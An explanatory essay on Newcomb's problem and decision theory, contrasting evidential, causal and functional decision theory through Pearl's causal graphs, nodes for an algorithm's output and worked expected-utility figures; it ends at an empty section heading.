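# Computing the consequences of a choice by intervening on the output of one's own decision algorithm in Newcomb-style problems

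## Newcomb's problem and the meaning of "what if I chose otherwise?"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options, given what it believes and wants. In a Newcomb-style problem, the payoffs depend partly on a prediction or a copy of the chooser's own reasoning. Such problems have divided decision theorists since the late 1960s. To compare options, an agent has to imagine taking each one, changing some facts and holding others fixed. When someone has already predicted the choice, it is unclear whether the prediction should change with the imagined choice or stay fixed. Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) are the two established answers. A third family, which began with timeless decision theory (TDT) and continued with functional decision theory (FDT), treats a choice as the output of an algorithm and a good predictor as having, in effect,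 computed the same output in advance.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle known as Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in such cases has already forecast the agent's choice and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the paper that introduced FDT, uses the 99% figure.

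| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, and the boxes' contents are already fixed, so it seems the agent should take both. One option dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, and choosing a dominated option looks like a clear mistake. Yet nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000, while nearly everyone who takes one leaves with $1,000,000. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner had Robert Nozick, the philosopher who first published the puzzle, answer readers' letters about it in Gardner's Scientific American column. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both; the rest proposed ways to cheat or said the set-up was impossible. Nozick found both arguments powerful and thought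 the difficulty was explaining what was wrong with either.

Dominance reasoning can fail when the states depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. This reasoning fails because studying changes his chance of passing. Dominance should therefore be applied only to states that do not depend on the act, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what "depend" means there. The contents of box B are strongly correlated with what the agent does now but do not causally depend on it.

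### Expected utility and the disputed "if"

All the theories at issue tell an agent to maximise expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how probable each would be:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of an outcome, a number for how much the agent values it, with a dollar counting as one unit here. P(a ↪ o) is the probability that o comes about in the hypothetical in which the agent does a. Such a hypothetical is an altered model of the world that the agent builds to evaluate one option. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to decide and can then discard, without having to believe them.

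Evidential and causal theories disagree only about how to read the hooked arrow, "if I do a, then o". In 1999 the philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem that covers both, because it leaves open how an agent should assess what would happen under each option. Two theorists can therefore agree about the money, the predictor's record and the rule of maximising, but disagree about whether to take one box or both because they read the arrow differently.

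The question "what if I chose otherwise?" has two readings in English. Suppose a sensible woman can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If she did take the $1 bill, she probably had a reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. This is an indicative conditional, which concerns what to believe on learning that something is so. But if she were to take the $1 bill, she would be $99 poorer. This is a counterfactual, which concerns what would follow from making something so. In a 1981 passage that Fusco (2024) quotes, David Lewis traced the dispute over Newcomb's problem to this difference. One-boxers are persuaded by the indicative "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire." Lewis, a two-boxer, was moved by the counterfactual that if he took only one box, he would be a thousand dollars worse off than if he took both.

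### Seeing and doing on a causal graph

Grammar doesn't determine what to compute, so the TDT and FDT papers use the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which give each reading its own calculation. In Pearl's stock example, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and a wet pavement is likely to be slippery.

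Season → Rain → Wet → Slippery

Season → Sprinkler → Wet

The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. An arrow, as Pearl (2019) explains in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, records which variable responds to which: smoke responds to fire, so the arrow runs from fire to smoke. Since each variable responds directly only to its parents, the probability of a complete state of affairs is a product with one factor per variable (the vertical bar means "given"):

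P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives sample probabilities for one such state. The chance that it is summer is 25%. In summer, the chance of no rain is 80% and the chance that the sprinkler is on is 30%. If the sprinkler is on and there is no rain, the pavement is wet with probability 99%, and a wet pavement is slippery with probability 80%. Multiplying these gives a probability of a little under 5% for the whole combination.

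The missing arrows are informative too. No arrow runs from the season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through rain, the sprinkler and wetness. Once somebody knows that the pavement is wet, learning about the season or the rain doesn't help them predict how slippery it is. Wetness is therefore said to screen off slipperiness from everything further up the graph. Rain and the sprinkler are correlated over the year but independent within a season, so the season screens them off from each other. New knowledge can also create a correlation, as Pearl (2014) shows in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*. If somebody knows the season and then learns that the pavement is slippery, rain and the sprinkler become correlated, since ruling out one source of water makes the other more likely.

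We can extend Yudkowsky's example by assuming that, outside summer, it rains on 60% of days and the sprinkler is on for 10% of days. A neighbour sees the sprinkler running. The probability of a summer day with the sprinkler on is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, and the probability of a day in the rest of the year with the sprinkler on is 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075. Her probability that it is summer therefore rises from 25% to 50%, and her probability of rain falls from 50% to 40%. She has conditioned on what she saw, updating all her beliefs, about causes as well as effects.

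Suppose instead that she climbs the fence and turns the sprinkler on herself. She then can't infer anything about the season from the fact that it is running. Pearl represents such an act as an intervention, written do(Sprinkler = on). We delete the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, set the sprinkler to "on", and recompute only the variables downstream. This removes the factor P(sprinkler | season) from the product above and leaves the other four. The probability of summer stays at 25% and that of rain at 50%, while the probabilities of a wet and a slippery pavement rise.

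Conditioning requires only a probability distribution, while intervening also requires the graph, because the same probabilities can fit arrows that point in opposite directions. For example, data on how often fire and smoke occur together fit both an arrow from fire to smoke and an arrow from smoke to fire, but only the first graph gives the correct prediction that clearing the smoke will not put out the fire.

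### The two classical answers

A graph for Newcomb's problem needs a variable for the agent's predisposition, the state of mind that the predictor examined. The predisposition influences both the act and the prediction. The prediction determines whether box B is full, and the act and the contents of the box together determine the payoff.

Predisposition → Act → Payoff

Predisposition → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

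An agent who follows EDT reads P(a ↪ o) as P(o | a), and so conditions on the act. Taking one box is evidence of a one-boxing predisposition, hence of a prediction of one-boxing, hence of a full box. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the sums are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum, but this is a slip, since they later give $990,000 for an FDT agent with the same probabilities and payoffs.) She would do the same with a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss, provided that she values money in proportion to its amount. If the predictor is right with probability q, one-boxing has an expected value of q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,001,000 − q × $1,000,000. The two are equal at q = 0.5005, a threshold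 that many of Gardner's correspondents also found.

An agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an action a using P(o | a), the probability of outcome o given a, which is a ratio with P(a) in the denominator. This ratio is undefined for one-boxing, so she takes both boxes because she has no other option to compare that with under EDT.

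The other complication is screening off. If the agent could read her own predisposition as accurately as the predictor did, her act would give her no further evidence about box B, and two-boxing would have the higher expected value even under EDT. Yudkowsky recounts Ellery Eells's argument from the 1980s that an evidential agent who treats her own tentative decisions as evidence, and then reconsiders, ends up taking both boxes. The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 therefore apply to an agent who is still unsure of her predisposition.

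CDT replaces P(o | a) with P(o | do(a)). The agent cuts the arrow from predisposition to act, sets the act directly, and follows the arrows forward. Box B is not downstream of the act, so the intervention does not change the probability p that it is full.

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher for every value of p, the agent's probability that the opaque box contains $1 million. If p is one half, the agent compares $500,000 with $501,000. An agent who knows that she reasons this way should expect the predictor to have foreseen it, which lowers p to about 0.01. She then compares $10,000 with $11,000 and still takes both boxes. Many of Gardner's readers thought the dominance argument was an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that this was too simple, because the argument's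 defenders fully expect to get $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

The two theories usually agree, because conditioning on an act and intervening on it give the same numbers whenever the act is correlated with the things the agent cares about only because it causes them. On either theory, the student should study. The theories disagree when some of the correlation comes from a common cause, such as the predisposition here. The evidential agent keeps that correlation when she evaluates her options, and the causal agent removes it. Each does the same with any other common cause, such as the smoking lesion, an imaginary defect that makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Neither calculation treats the predictor differently from the lesion, even though the predictor made her forecast by working out what the agent would decide.

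### Which variable to set

Nozick published the puzzle in 1969 as a conflict between dominance and the maximisation of expected utility. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed reconciling the two by weighting each outcome o by the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do a, then o would obtain" instead of the probability of o given a. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this idea in print in 1978 and distinguished causal from evidential decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The third option took shape largely outside academic philosophy. Eliezer Yudkowsky outlined TDT in posts on the forum Less Wrong in 2009 and set it out at length in the 2010 manuscript, which the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published. Wei Dai proposed the related updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Yudkowsky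 and Soares followed with FDT in 2017 and named Dai, David Gauthier, Gary Drescher, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn among those who had explored similar ideas. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares brought the theory into philosophy journals in 2020 with *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

TDT and FDT apply CDT's graph surgery to a different variable. Pearl's method shows how to set a variable and recompute what follows, but it doesn't specify which variable represents an agent's choice. *Decision theory*, a 2009 Less Wrong post, lists three candidates. An agent can set her act, as in CDT, and take both boxes. She can set the physical circuitry that links her perceptions to her actions. The predictor examined that circuitry, so one-boxing circuitry comes with a full box, and the agent takes one box. Or she can set the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs, which also leads her to take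 one box.

The last two candidates, the agent's circuitry and the output of her algorithm, lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem but to different choices when she plays a game with a distant copy of herself. In this game, she and the copy each decide, without any contact, whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Her circuitry has no influence on the copy, so setting it doesn't change the copy's choice, and she refuses. If she instead sets the output of the algorithm they both run, the copy's choice changes with hers, and she cooperates. She therefore has to settle which of these variables her choice is before she can work out what would happen if she chose otherwise.

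## Adding the algorithm's output to the causal graph

An agent can set the output of her algorithm only in a causal graph that contains it, and the ordinary graph of Newcomb's problem leaves it out. In that graph, the act and the prediction are correlated because both depend on the agent's predisposition, a physical state that the predictor examined. Yudkowsky argues that a physical common cause cannot account for the whole correlation. If he is right, anyone who draws a causal graph of the problem has to add another node, whatever she thinks about one-boxing.

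### Two calculators and a missing cause

Causal graphs rely on the Markov condition, which says that the influences on one variable that are left out of the graph must be independent of those on any other. If neither of two variables affects the other, and nobody has observed anything they both affect, then they can be correlated only through shared causes, which together screen them off from each other.

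Yudkowsky illustrates the condition with dice. He rolls a die, seals two copies of the result in envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. At each place a confederate rolls another die and adds the two numbers. A graph with only the two local dice wrongly implies that the sums are independent. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the envelope holds at least a 4, so the sum on Neptune must be at least 5. Adding the first die as a common cause corrects the error. An observer who sees the first roll will find the sums independent, because she is uncertain only about the local rolls.

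We can replace the envelopes with two calculators from the same factory. Both are set to compute 678 × 987 and display the answer at the same moment, too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Beforehand, an observer checks both transistor by transistor and confirms that each will multiply correctly. She does not do the multiplication herself, but somebody she trusts tells her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

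Factory → Calculator in Mongolia → Display in Mongolia

Factory → Calculator on Neptune → Display on Neptune

She gives each display a 50% chance of showing 669,186. Since she has already inspected every physical common cause, this graph makes the displays independent and gives a 25% chance that both show 669,186 and a 50% chance that they disagree. But she is practically certain they will agree.

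The mistake would cost her money. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168. Using the graph, she would value it at $25, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody sensible would pay ten cents for it. Another ticket pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 or Neptune shows 669,168. If the machines agree, one of these must happen, so the ticket is a bargain at $2. Using the graph, she would give it only a 75% chance of paying and value it at about $1.58.

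A more thorough search for physical causes would not help, as Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, shows with a short proof. Let s₁ and s₂ be the physical states of the two calculators, o₁ and o₂ their outputs, and c any physical factor that makes the states alike. The ordinary graph gives

P(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂) = Σ P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂) × P(s₁ | c) × P(s₂ | c) × P(c)

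where the sum runs over the values of c. The first two factors do not mention c, so we can take them outside the sum. What remains inside adds up to P(s₁, s₂), and dividing both sides by that leaves

P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

The outputs are independent once we know the states, whatever c was. Merging the two displays into a single variable would be no better, because one machine might have a fault in the mechanism that carries digits, and the graph has to allow the displays to differ.

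What the graph lacks is the answer to the sum. Yudkowsky adds it as a node with two arrows out of it:

Result of 678 × 987 → Display in Mongolia

Result of 678 × 987 → Display on Neptune

Each display now has two parents: the state of the calculator, which determines what function the machine computes and whether it works, and the result, which determines what a working machine will show. If the observer sees 669,186 appear in Mongolia, she correctly infers that this is the product, and therefore what the display on Neptune shows. Once she knows the product, her remaining uncertainties about the two displays, such as whether a stray particle hit a circuit, are independent again, and the Markov condition holds. Yudkowsky treats the new node as latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly. People learn a product only through a physical process that they believe tracks it, such as using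 a pocket calculator or pencil and paper.

Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives a shorter version of the argument, in which calculators on Mars and Venus compute 123 × 456. He invites readers to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts. The argument shows only what someone must add if she keeps using causal graphs, and she could give them up instead. A graph can easily include a single unknown product, but Yudkowsky himself thinks graphs are poorly suited to mathematical knowledge in general, such as a web of connected theorems. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes D in a physical chain, knowing A usually leaves some doubt about D, whereas if A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, knowing A settles D.

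### Probability for a number that is already fixed

The 50% figure is a degree of belief, though some statisticians would object to it because the product of 678 and 987 is fixed, not random. A die already rolled and sealed in an envelope also has a fixed value, and most people are happy to give it a probability. A gambler has to act on some degree of belief in either case. Yudkowsky imagines offering the objector a choice between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. The second option kills him 15 times out of 16, so if he prefers the first, he is treating 669,186 as less than 15/16 probable. A series of similar choices would show that his degree of belief is close to one half.

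The observer is logically uncertain, meaning that she knows the inputs and the rules but not what they lead to. A reasoner who immediately knew every consequence of her beliefs would never have this uncertainty. After inspecting the calculators, she would know what both displays were going to show, so her graph would not need the extra node. The node is for reasoners with limited time and computing power. Yudkowsky gives no method for assigning the probabilities, and says that asking a human mathematician will do for now.

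He also distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and its result depends on the number it is given. "678 × 987" is a computation, which includes the input and so gives the same answer wherever it runs. An agent's output node therefore stands for what her algorithm returns on her particular input, and a different input needs a different node.

### From calculators to predictors

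To treat a decision as the result of a computation, we first need to represent it in the graph as something with causes. Pearl's surgery leaves the variable it sets without parents, which can make a choice look as if it had no causes. Medical researchers don't assume this about their own choices. If a doctor used her own judgment to decide which patients received a new drug, how ill they looked would influence her, and this would violate the Markov condition. Researchers therefore toss coins or use a pseudo-random program. The program is deterministic, and it works only because its output is unrelated to the patients' health. If they ran it again from the same starting number to allocate the same patients in a second trial, the people who received the first drug would also receive the second, and nobody could separate the effects of the two.

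Yudkowsky's version of Newcomb's problem features Andy, an agent whose mind runs on hardware that others can copy exactly. At 7 a.m. the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings. They run the copy, play it a recording that explains the problem, and watch what it chooses. They put $1,000,000 in box B if the copy takes only that box. At 8 a.m. the original Andy, who has heard the same recording, makes his choice.

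Andy's state at 7 a.m. → Simulated choice → Box B → Payoff

Andy's state at 7 a.m. → Choice at 8 a.m. → Payoff

Output of Andy's algorithm → Simulated choice

Output of Andy's algorithm → Choice at 8 a.m.

The 7 a.m. state has an arrow to the simulated choice because the experimenters copied that state, and an arrow to the later choice because Andy at 8 a.m. developed from Andy at 7 a.m. The simulated choice has an arrow to box B because the experimenters fill the box according to that choice. The contents of the box and the choice at 8 a.m. together determine the payoff. These physical arrows make up the ordinary graph. The other two arrows run from the output node to the simulated choice and the choice at 8 a.m., the two places where the computation takes place. They are needed, as before, because somebody who knew every detail of Andy's state at 7 a.m. but could not work out what he would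 decide would still expect the two choices to match.

The graph has no arrow from the choice at 8 a.m. to box B, so it involves no backward causation. It also has no arrow from Andy's physical state to the output node, because his state determines which computation he carries out but not the result of that computation.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a simpler graph, in which the output node takes the place of the agent's predisposition:

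Output → Act → Payoff

Output → Prediction → Box B → Payoff

If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the prediction has a second parent, which records whether she made a mistake on this occasion.

Such a graph describes beliefs and does not yet recommend a choice. Anyone who thinks it 60% likely that Andy will take one box, including Andy himself, should also think it 60% likely that box B is full. Yudkowsky imagines a causal decision theorist called Bob who has watched a thousand games. Whenever Bob sees a player take only box B, he correctly expects the box to be full. When his own turn comes, he cuts his act off from its causes and reasons as though his choice had no connection with the box. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should be a special case.

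Bob can answer, as Yudkowsky also points out, that to picture himself taking one box "instead", he should imagine an outside force, unknown to the predictor, pressing the button for him. In that case he would find the box empty. Bob can accept that the output node correctly describes what is evidence for what, and still deny that it is the variable he should set. The calculator argument therefore supports adding the node better than it supports intervening on it.

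### Whether numbers push matter about

In Yudkowsky's account, an arrow from the result of a multiplication to a calculator screen in Mongolia describes how our uncertainty is organised. He calls the node for the result the "Platonic output", but he rejects the reading that arithmetic acts on the physical world. Uncertainty about a computation shows "causelike behavior", meaning that it obeys the same rules of dependence, inference and screening off as uncertainty about physical causes. He adds that calculators aren't part of fundamental physics either, yet a graph with a node called "calculator" still makes good predictions.

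A commenter on *Decision theory*, the 2009 post that compares candidates for the variable to set, proposed doing without the abstract node and relating the two physical processes directly. Similarly, when we say that two plants are alike, we compare them with each other, without supposing that both are instances of an ideal plant. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether computations exist as abstract objects, and say they posit one only to keep the exposition simple.

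A direct arrow between the two calculators would give wrong predictions, however. If it ran from the Mongolian display to the Neptunian one, the graph would imply that taping a false number over the screen in Mongolia changes the number on Neptune. If the displays instead share a common parent, the graph correctly implies that interfering with one does not affect the other.

But the same test shows how the new arrows differ from ordinary ones. We can wet a pavement or tape over a screen and see what follows, but nobody can change the result of 678 × 987. Uncertainty about the result justifies using the node for inference, as when the observer reads one display and predicts the other. To perform surgery on the node, we must work out what would follow if the computation had a result that it may not have, and the calculator example alone does not show how to do that.

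### How an agent can refer to its own output

An agent who uses such a graph has to include a node for the output of the reasoning she is currently doing. This seems to risk a regress, because her model of the world must describe her algorithm, which consults her model of the world, which describes her algorithm, and so on.

Separating the name of a quantity from its value removes part of the difficulty. We can write "678 × 987", which specifies an exact number, without knowing what that number is. Likewise, the agent needs only a variable whose name means "what this algorithm returns when given this model". Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing that variable, which the agent manipulates in her model, with the action that the finished calculation produces.

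The name still has to describe the whole algorithm and the whole model, including the part of the model where the name itself appears. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can manage this. His recursion theorem, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) sets it out, concerns any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs. For every such f there is a program e with

φ_e = φ_f(e)

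where φ_e stands for the behaviour of program e. In other words, some program behaves exactly as its own transformed version does. Now choose an f that takes the text of any program and returns a new program, "carry out such-and-such a task using that text". The program e that the theorem guarantees will carry out the task using its own text.

The usual technique is called quining, and an English instruction shows how it works:

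Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes it out in full. The instruction contains one quoted fragment and a rule for rebuilding the whole from it, so it doesn't need a full copy of itself, which would have to contain another copy in turn. An agent's model can describe the agent in the same way, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call the self-reference harmless.

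The theorem guarantees that the agent can refer to herself, but not that she will reason sensibly when she does. In an example that Yudkowsky takes from Gary Drescher, an agent has one action worth 7 and another worth 6. She works out the value of the first, then turns to the second and reasons, "Suppose I choose this one. I always choose the best option, and I know of one worth 7, so this one must be worth at least 7." Each step follows, but the conclusion is false. She has reasoned backwards from a supposed output to the values that would have led to it. Yudkowsky prevents this by cutting the output node off from everything that produces it, including the agent's own evaluations, so that when she supposes an output, she can infer nothing about why she would have given it.

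### The act, the innards or the output

With the output node in the graph, an agent can set any of the three variables that *Decision theory* considers: her act, her circuitry (which Anna Salamon, who wrote the post, calls her "innards") or her output. She must treat the variable she sets as unconnected to everything that isn't downstream of it. So if she sets her circuitry, she must regard it as unrelated to anyone else's.

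To show how setting her innards differs from setting her output, Salamon has the agent play the prisoner's dilemma, as she did earlier with her distant copy, against Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants only paperclips. An agent who sets her innards cooperates only if having cooperative circuitry would physically cause Clippy to cooperate. An agent who sets her output also cooperates with a Clippy that cannot examine her, provided she thinks it likely enough that Clippy runs the same algorithm.

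Intervening on the agent's innards and intervening on her algorithm's output can also recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor worked from the agent's blueprint before anyone had built her. The blueprint affects both her innards and the prediction, so when she cuts her innards off from their causes, the prediction doesn't change and she takes both boxes. But if the predictor used the blueprint to run her reasoning, the prediction is still downstream of the algorithm's output, and an agent who intervenes on that output takes only one box.

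Several philosophers have moved the choice back from the act to something earlier in the agent. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, by Justin Fisher, develops David Gauthier's idea that the rationality of an act depends on how well agents disposed to act that way can expect to do. Fisher concedes that appeals to intuition do not decide between this theory and CDT. He argues for his own on the grounds that it better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality. In a causal graph, the natural variable for his theory is the agent's predisposition, which is similar to Salamon's innards.

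Wolfgang Spohn came to one-boxing after long defending two-boxing. In *Dependency Equilibria* he describes himself as a fervent defender of two-boxing since 1978, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box and can do so without giving up their theory. An ordinary decision model contains the options and their possible results. Spohn adds a "reflexive" model, which also shows how the agent's situation (her beliefs, desires and intentions) causes her to act. If a predictor responds to that situation, then the situation causes both the prediction and the act, and a causal theorist can take both effects into account without any mysterious causation.

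Spohn applies the same idea to the toxin puzzle, in which an eccentric will pay a large sum tonight to anyone who intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. The payment depends only on the intention, so by tomorrow there seems to be no reason to drink. Spohn argues that drinking can still be rational.

Altair thinks that Spohn's intention nodes do not quite capture what a node for a computation does. The two do differ, because Spohn's variable is a state of a particular person at a particular place and time, whereas the result of a computation is not tied to any one machine. Spohn's 2003 paper presents a rationalisation of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as its final result, so Altair is mistaken in reporting that it fails to obtain mutual cooperation. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, uses a method closer to Yudkowsky's. It keeps the causal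 graph, adds knowledge that is not causal, and also arrives at one-boxing.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, groups Spohn, Fisher and FDT together as different ways of acting as if one had committed oneself in advance. He doubts that a disposition to take one box is generally worth having. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge, but those who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Suppose someone must choose a disposition before knowing which problem she will face, with equal chances of each and perfect predictors in both. She gets an average of $500,500 if she chooses to one-box in the original problem and $501,000 if she chooses to two-box.

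The graph for Newcomb's Revenge needs separate nodes for the algorithm's output on the original problem and its output on the Revenge. The demon's decision depends on the output for the original problem, so an agent who already knows she faces the Revenge does not change what is in the box by setting her output for the Revenge.

### Setting the whole decision rule

A further candidate is the agent's decision rule, the complete mapping from what she might observe to what she would do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give it a node of its own. In a mechanised graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the decision rule. In Newcomb's problem the way the predictor makes her prediction depends on that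 rule:

Decision rule → Act → Payoff

Decision rule → Prediction mechanism → Prediction → Payoff

This removes the need for a vaguely specified predisposition. It also avoids a loop in the version of the problem where both boxes are transparent. There the agent sees the prediction before she acts, so an arrow runs from the prediction to her act. If the prediction also depended on her act, a second arrow would run back the other way, and causal graphs do not allow loops. If the prediction depends on her rule instead, the arrows run from the rule to the prediction and from the prediction to the act, without forming a loop.

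The decision rule can be treated as either a physical or a logical variable, and MacDermott and colleagues show that the choice matters when two players have identical source code. If the rule is physical, changing it means changing how the agent's own copy of the code compiles. Her twin's rule stays the same, because the two rules are connected only through their shared source code. If the rule is logical, changing it means changing how that code compiles everywhere, so an arrow runs from her rule to her twin's.

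The table below gives the advice MacDermott and colleagues derive for three problems. In the transparent version, the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The agent then sees that it is full.

| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act, read physically (CDT) | Two boxes | Two boxes | Refuse |
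| Her decision rule, read physically | One box | One box | Refuse |
| Her act, read logically, after updating on what she sees | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Her decision rule, read logically (FDT) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The advice for transparent boxes depends on whether the agent sets her rule without first updating on what she sees, and the advice for the twin depends on whether she interprets the variable logically. The physical decision rule agrees with Salamon's innards on both problems she discusses. It also has a practical advantage, since an experimenter could in principle assign rules at random to similar agents and record how they fared. Nobody has yet described an experiment that would reveal the effects of changing a logical variable.

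Yudkowsky and Soares's equation for FDT sets only the output for the input the agent actually has, while MacDermott and colleagues, for simplicity, treat it as setting the whole rule. The difference matters in some problems with several agents. Suppose experimenters make two copies of an agent, show one the number 1 and the other the number 2, and pay both if one presses button A and the other presses button B. The copy who sees 1 can set her output for that input to A or to B. If she has no idea what the algorithm returns for 2, each option gives her an even chance of winning, so she has no reason to prefer either. If she sets the whole rule, she can compare "A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2" with the alternatives and find that it wins every time. The reverse rule does equally well, but both copies will break the tie the same way because they run the same algorithm.

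Asking "What if I made my decisions with a different function?" still requires an agent to suppose that a fixed computation gives a different result. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent works out how she would do with each of a list of other functions and copies the best. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined the function she really uses, which is the one that runs through the list. To make the prediction change along with her choice, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function would have predicted as if it behaved like the substitute. She is then supposing that her own function returns something other than what it does return.

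## Setting the output and recomputing the payoffs

An agent who follows TDT or FDT supposes that her fixed algorithm returns each option in turn, and uses Pearl's surgery to work out what would follow. Yudkowsky summarised the idea in his August 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He wrote that an agent should choose as if she controlled the result of the computation she is carrying out, and of every copy and simulation of it.

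### The procedure, step by step

1. Draw a graph of the situation, with a node for everything that affects the payoff, including the output of the agent's algorithm.
2. Find the output node for the input she has actually received.
3. Delete every arrow that leads into that node.
4. Set the node to one of her options.
5. Follow the arrows out of the node and recompute each variable they reach, leaving all the others as they were.
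6. Multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability in this altered graph, and add up the results.
7. Go back to the original graph and repeat steps 3 to 6 for every other option.
8. Return the option with the highest total.

A thought experiment specifies the graph for step 1, but a real agent would have to discover it. Yudkowsky admits that his theory has gaps here, for example in how it handles computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly. Once the agent has the graph, the other steps are mechanical.

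The option she returns in step 8 is the actual value of the node she repeatedly set by intervention in step 4. Her algorithm arrives at its output by comparing the hypotheticals, so she does not first find out what it returns and then act on it. Fiona, the FDT agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, ends her deliberation with "so this decision procedure hereby outputs *onebox*".

### The formulas of 2009 and 2017

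Yudkowsky's 2009 posts give the rule for TDT as

argmax_A Σ_O Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

"Argmax" with the subscript A means "the option A that makes what follows as large as possible", and the sum runs over the possible outcomes O. The boxed arrow takes the place of the hooked arrow in the general formula for expected utility. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* defines P(X = x □→ Y | Z) as the probability that surgically setting node X to the value x leads to Y, given the facts Z. In the formula, X is the output of "this computation", the calculation the formula itself describes, and Z is everything else the agent knows about the world.

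Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in matching notation:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for her graph, x for what she has observed, and a for any of her options. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value given the conditions after the bar. Act and Obs are the nodes for her physical act and her observation. In the second equation, "FDT" on the left is the action the agent takes, and the underlined letters on the right are the name of her output node.

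The CDT and FDT equations differ in two places. A CDT agent sets the node for her act, while an FDT agent sets the node for her algorithm's output. A CDT agent also conditions on her observation, while an FDT agent uses hers only to determine which node to set. If she had observed y instead of x, she would set FDT(P̲, G̲, y̲). In the standard Newcomb's problem, the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so only the first difference matters.

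Ideally, an FDT agent would have an operator that took any mathematical statement and adjusted her beliefs to a scenario in which it was true, and she would apply it to "my algorithm returns a". Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to define such an operator, so they put the necessary information into the graph G. In addition to the causal arrows that a CDT agent's graph has, an FDT agent's graph has arrows showing how events depend on the results of computations, so she can use Pearl's do operator unchanged.

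In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize the contrast with the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." They explain that the agent still chooses an action, and that she considers changes in her algorithm's output only to work out which action to take. She is not choosing which algorithm to have, though the slogan could suggest that.

### Newcomb's problem worked through

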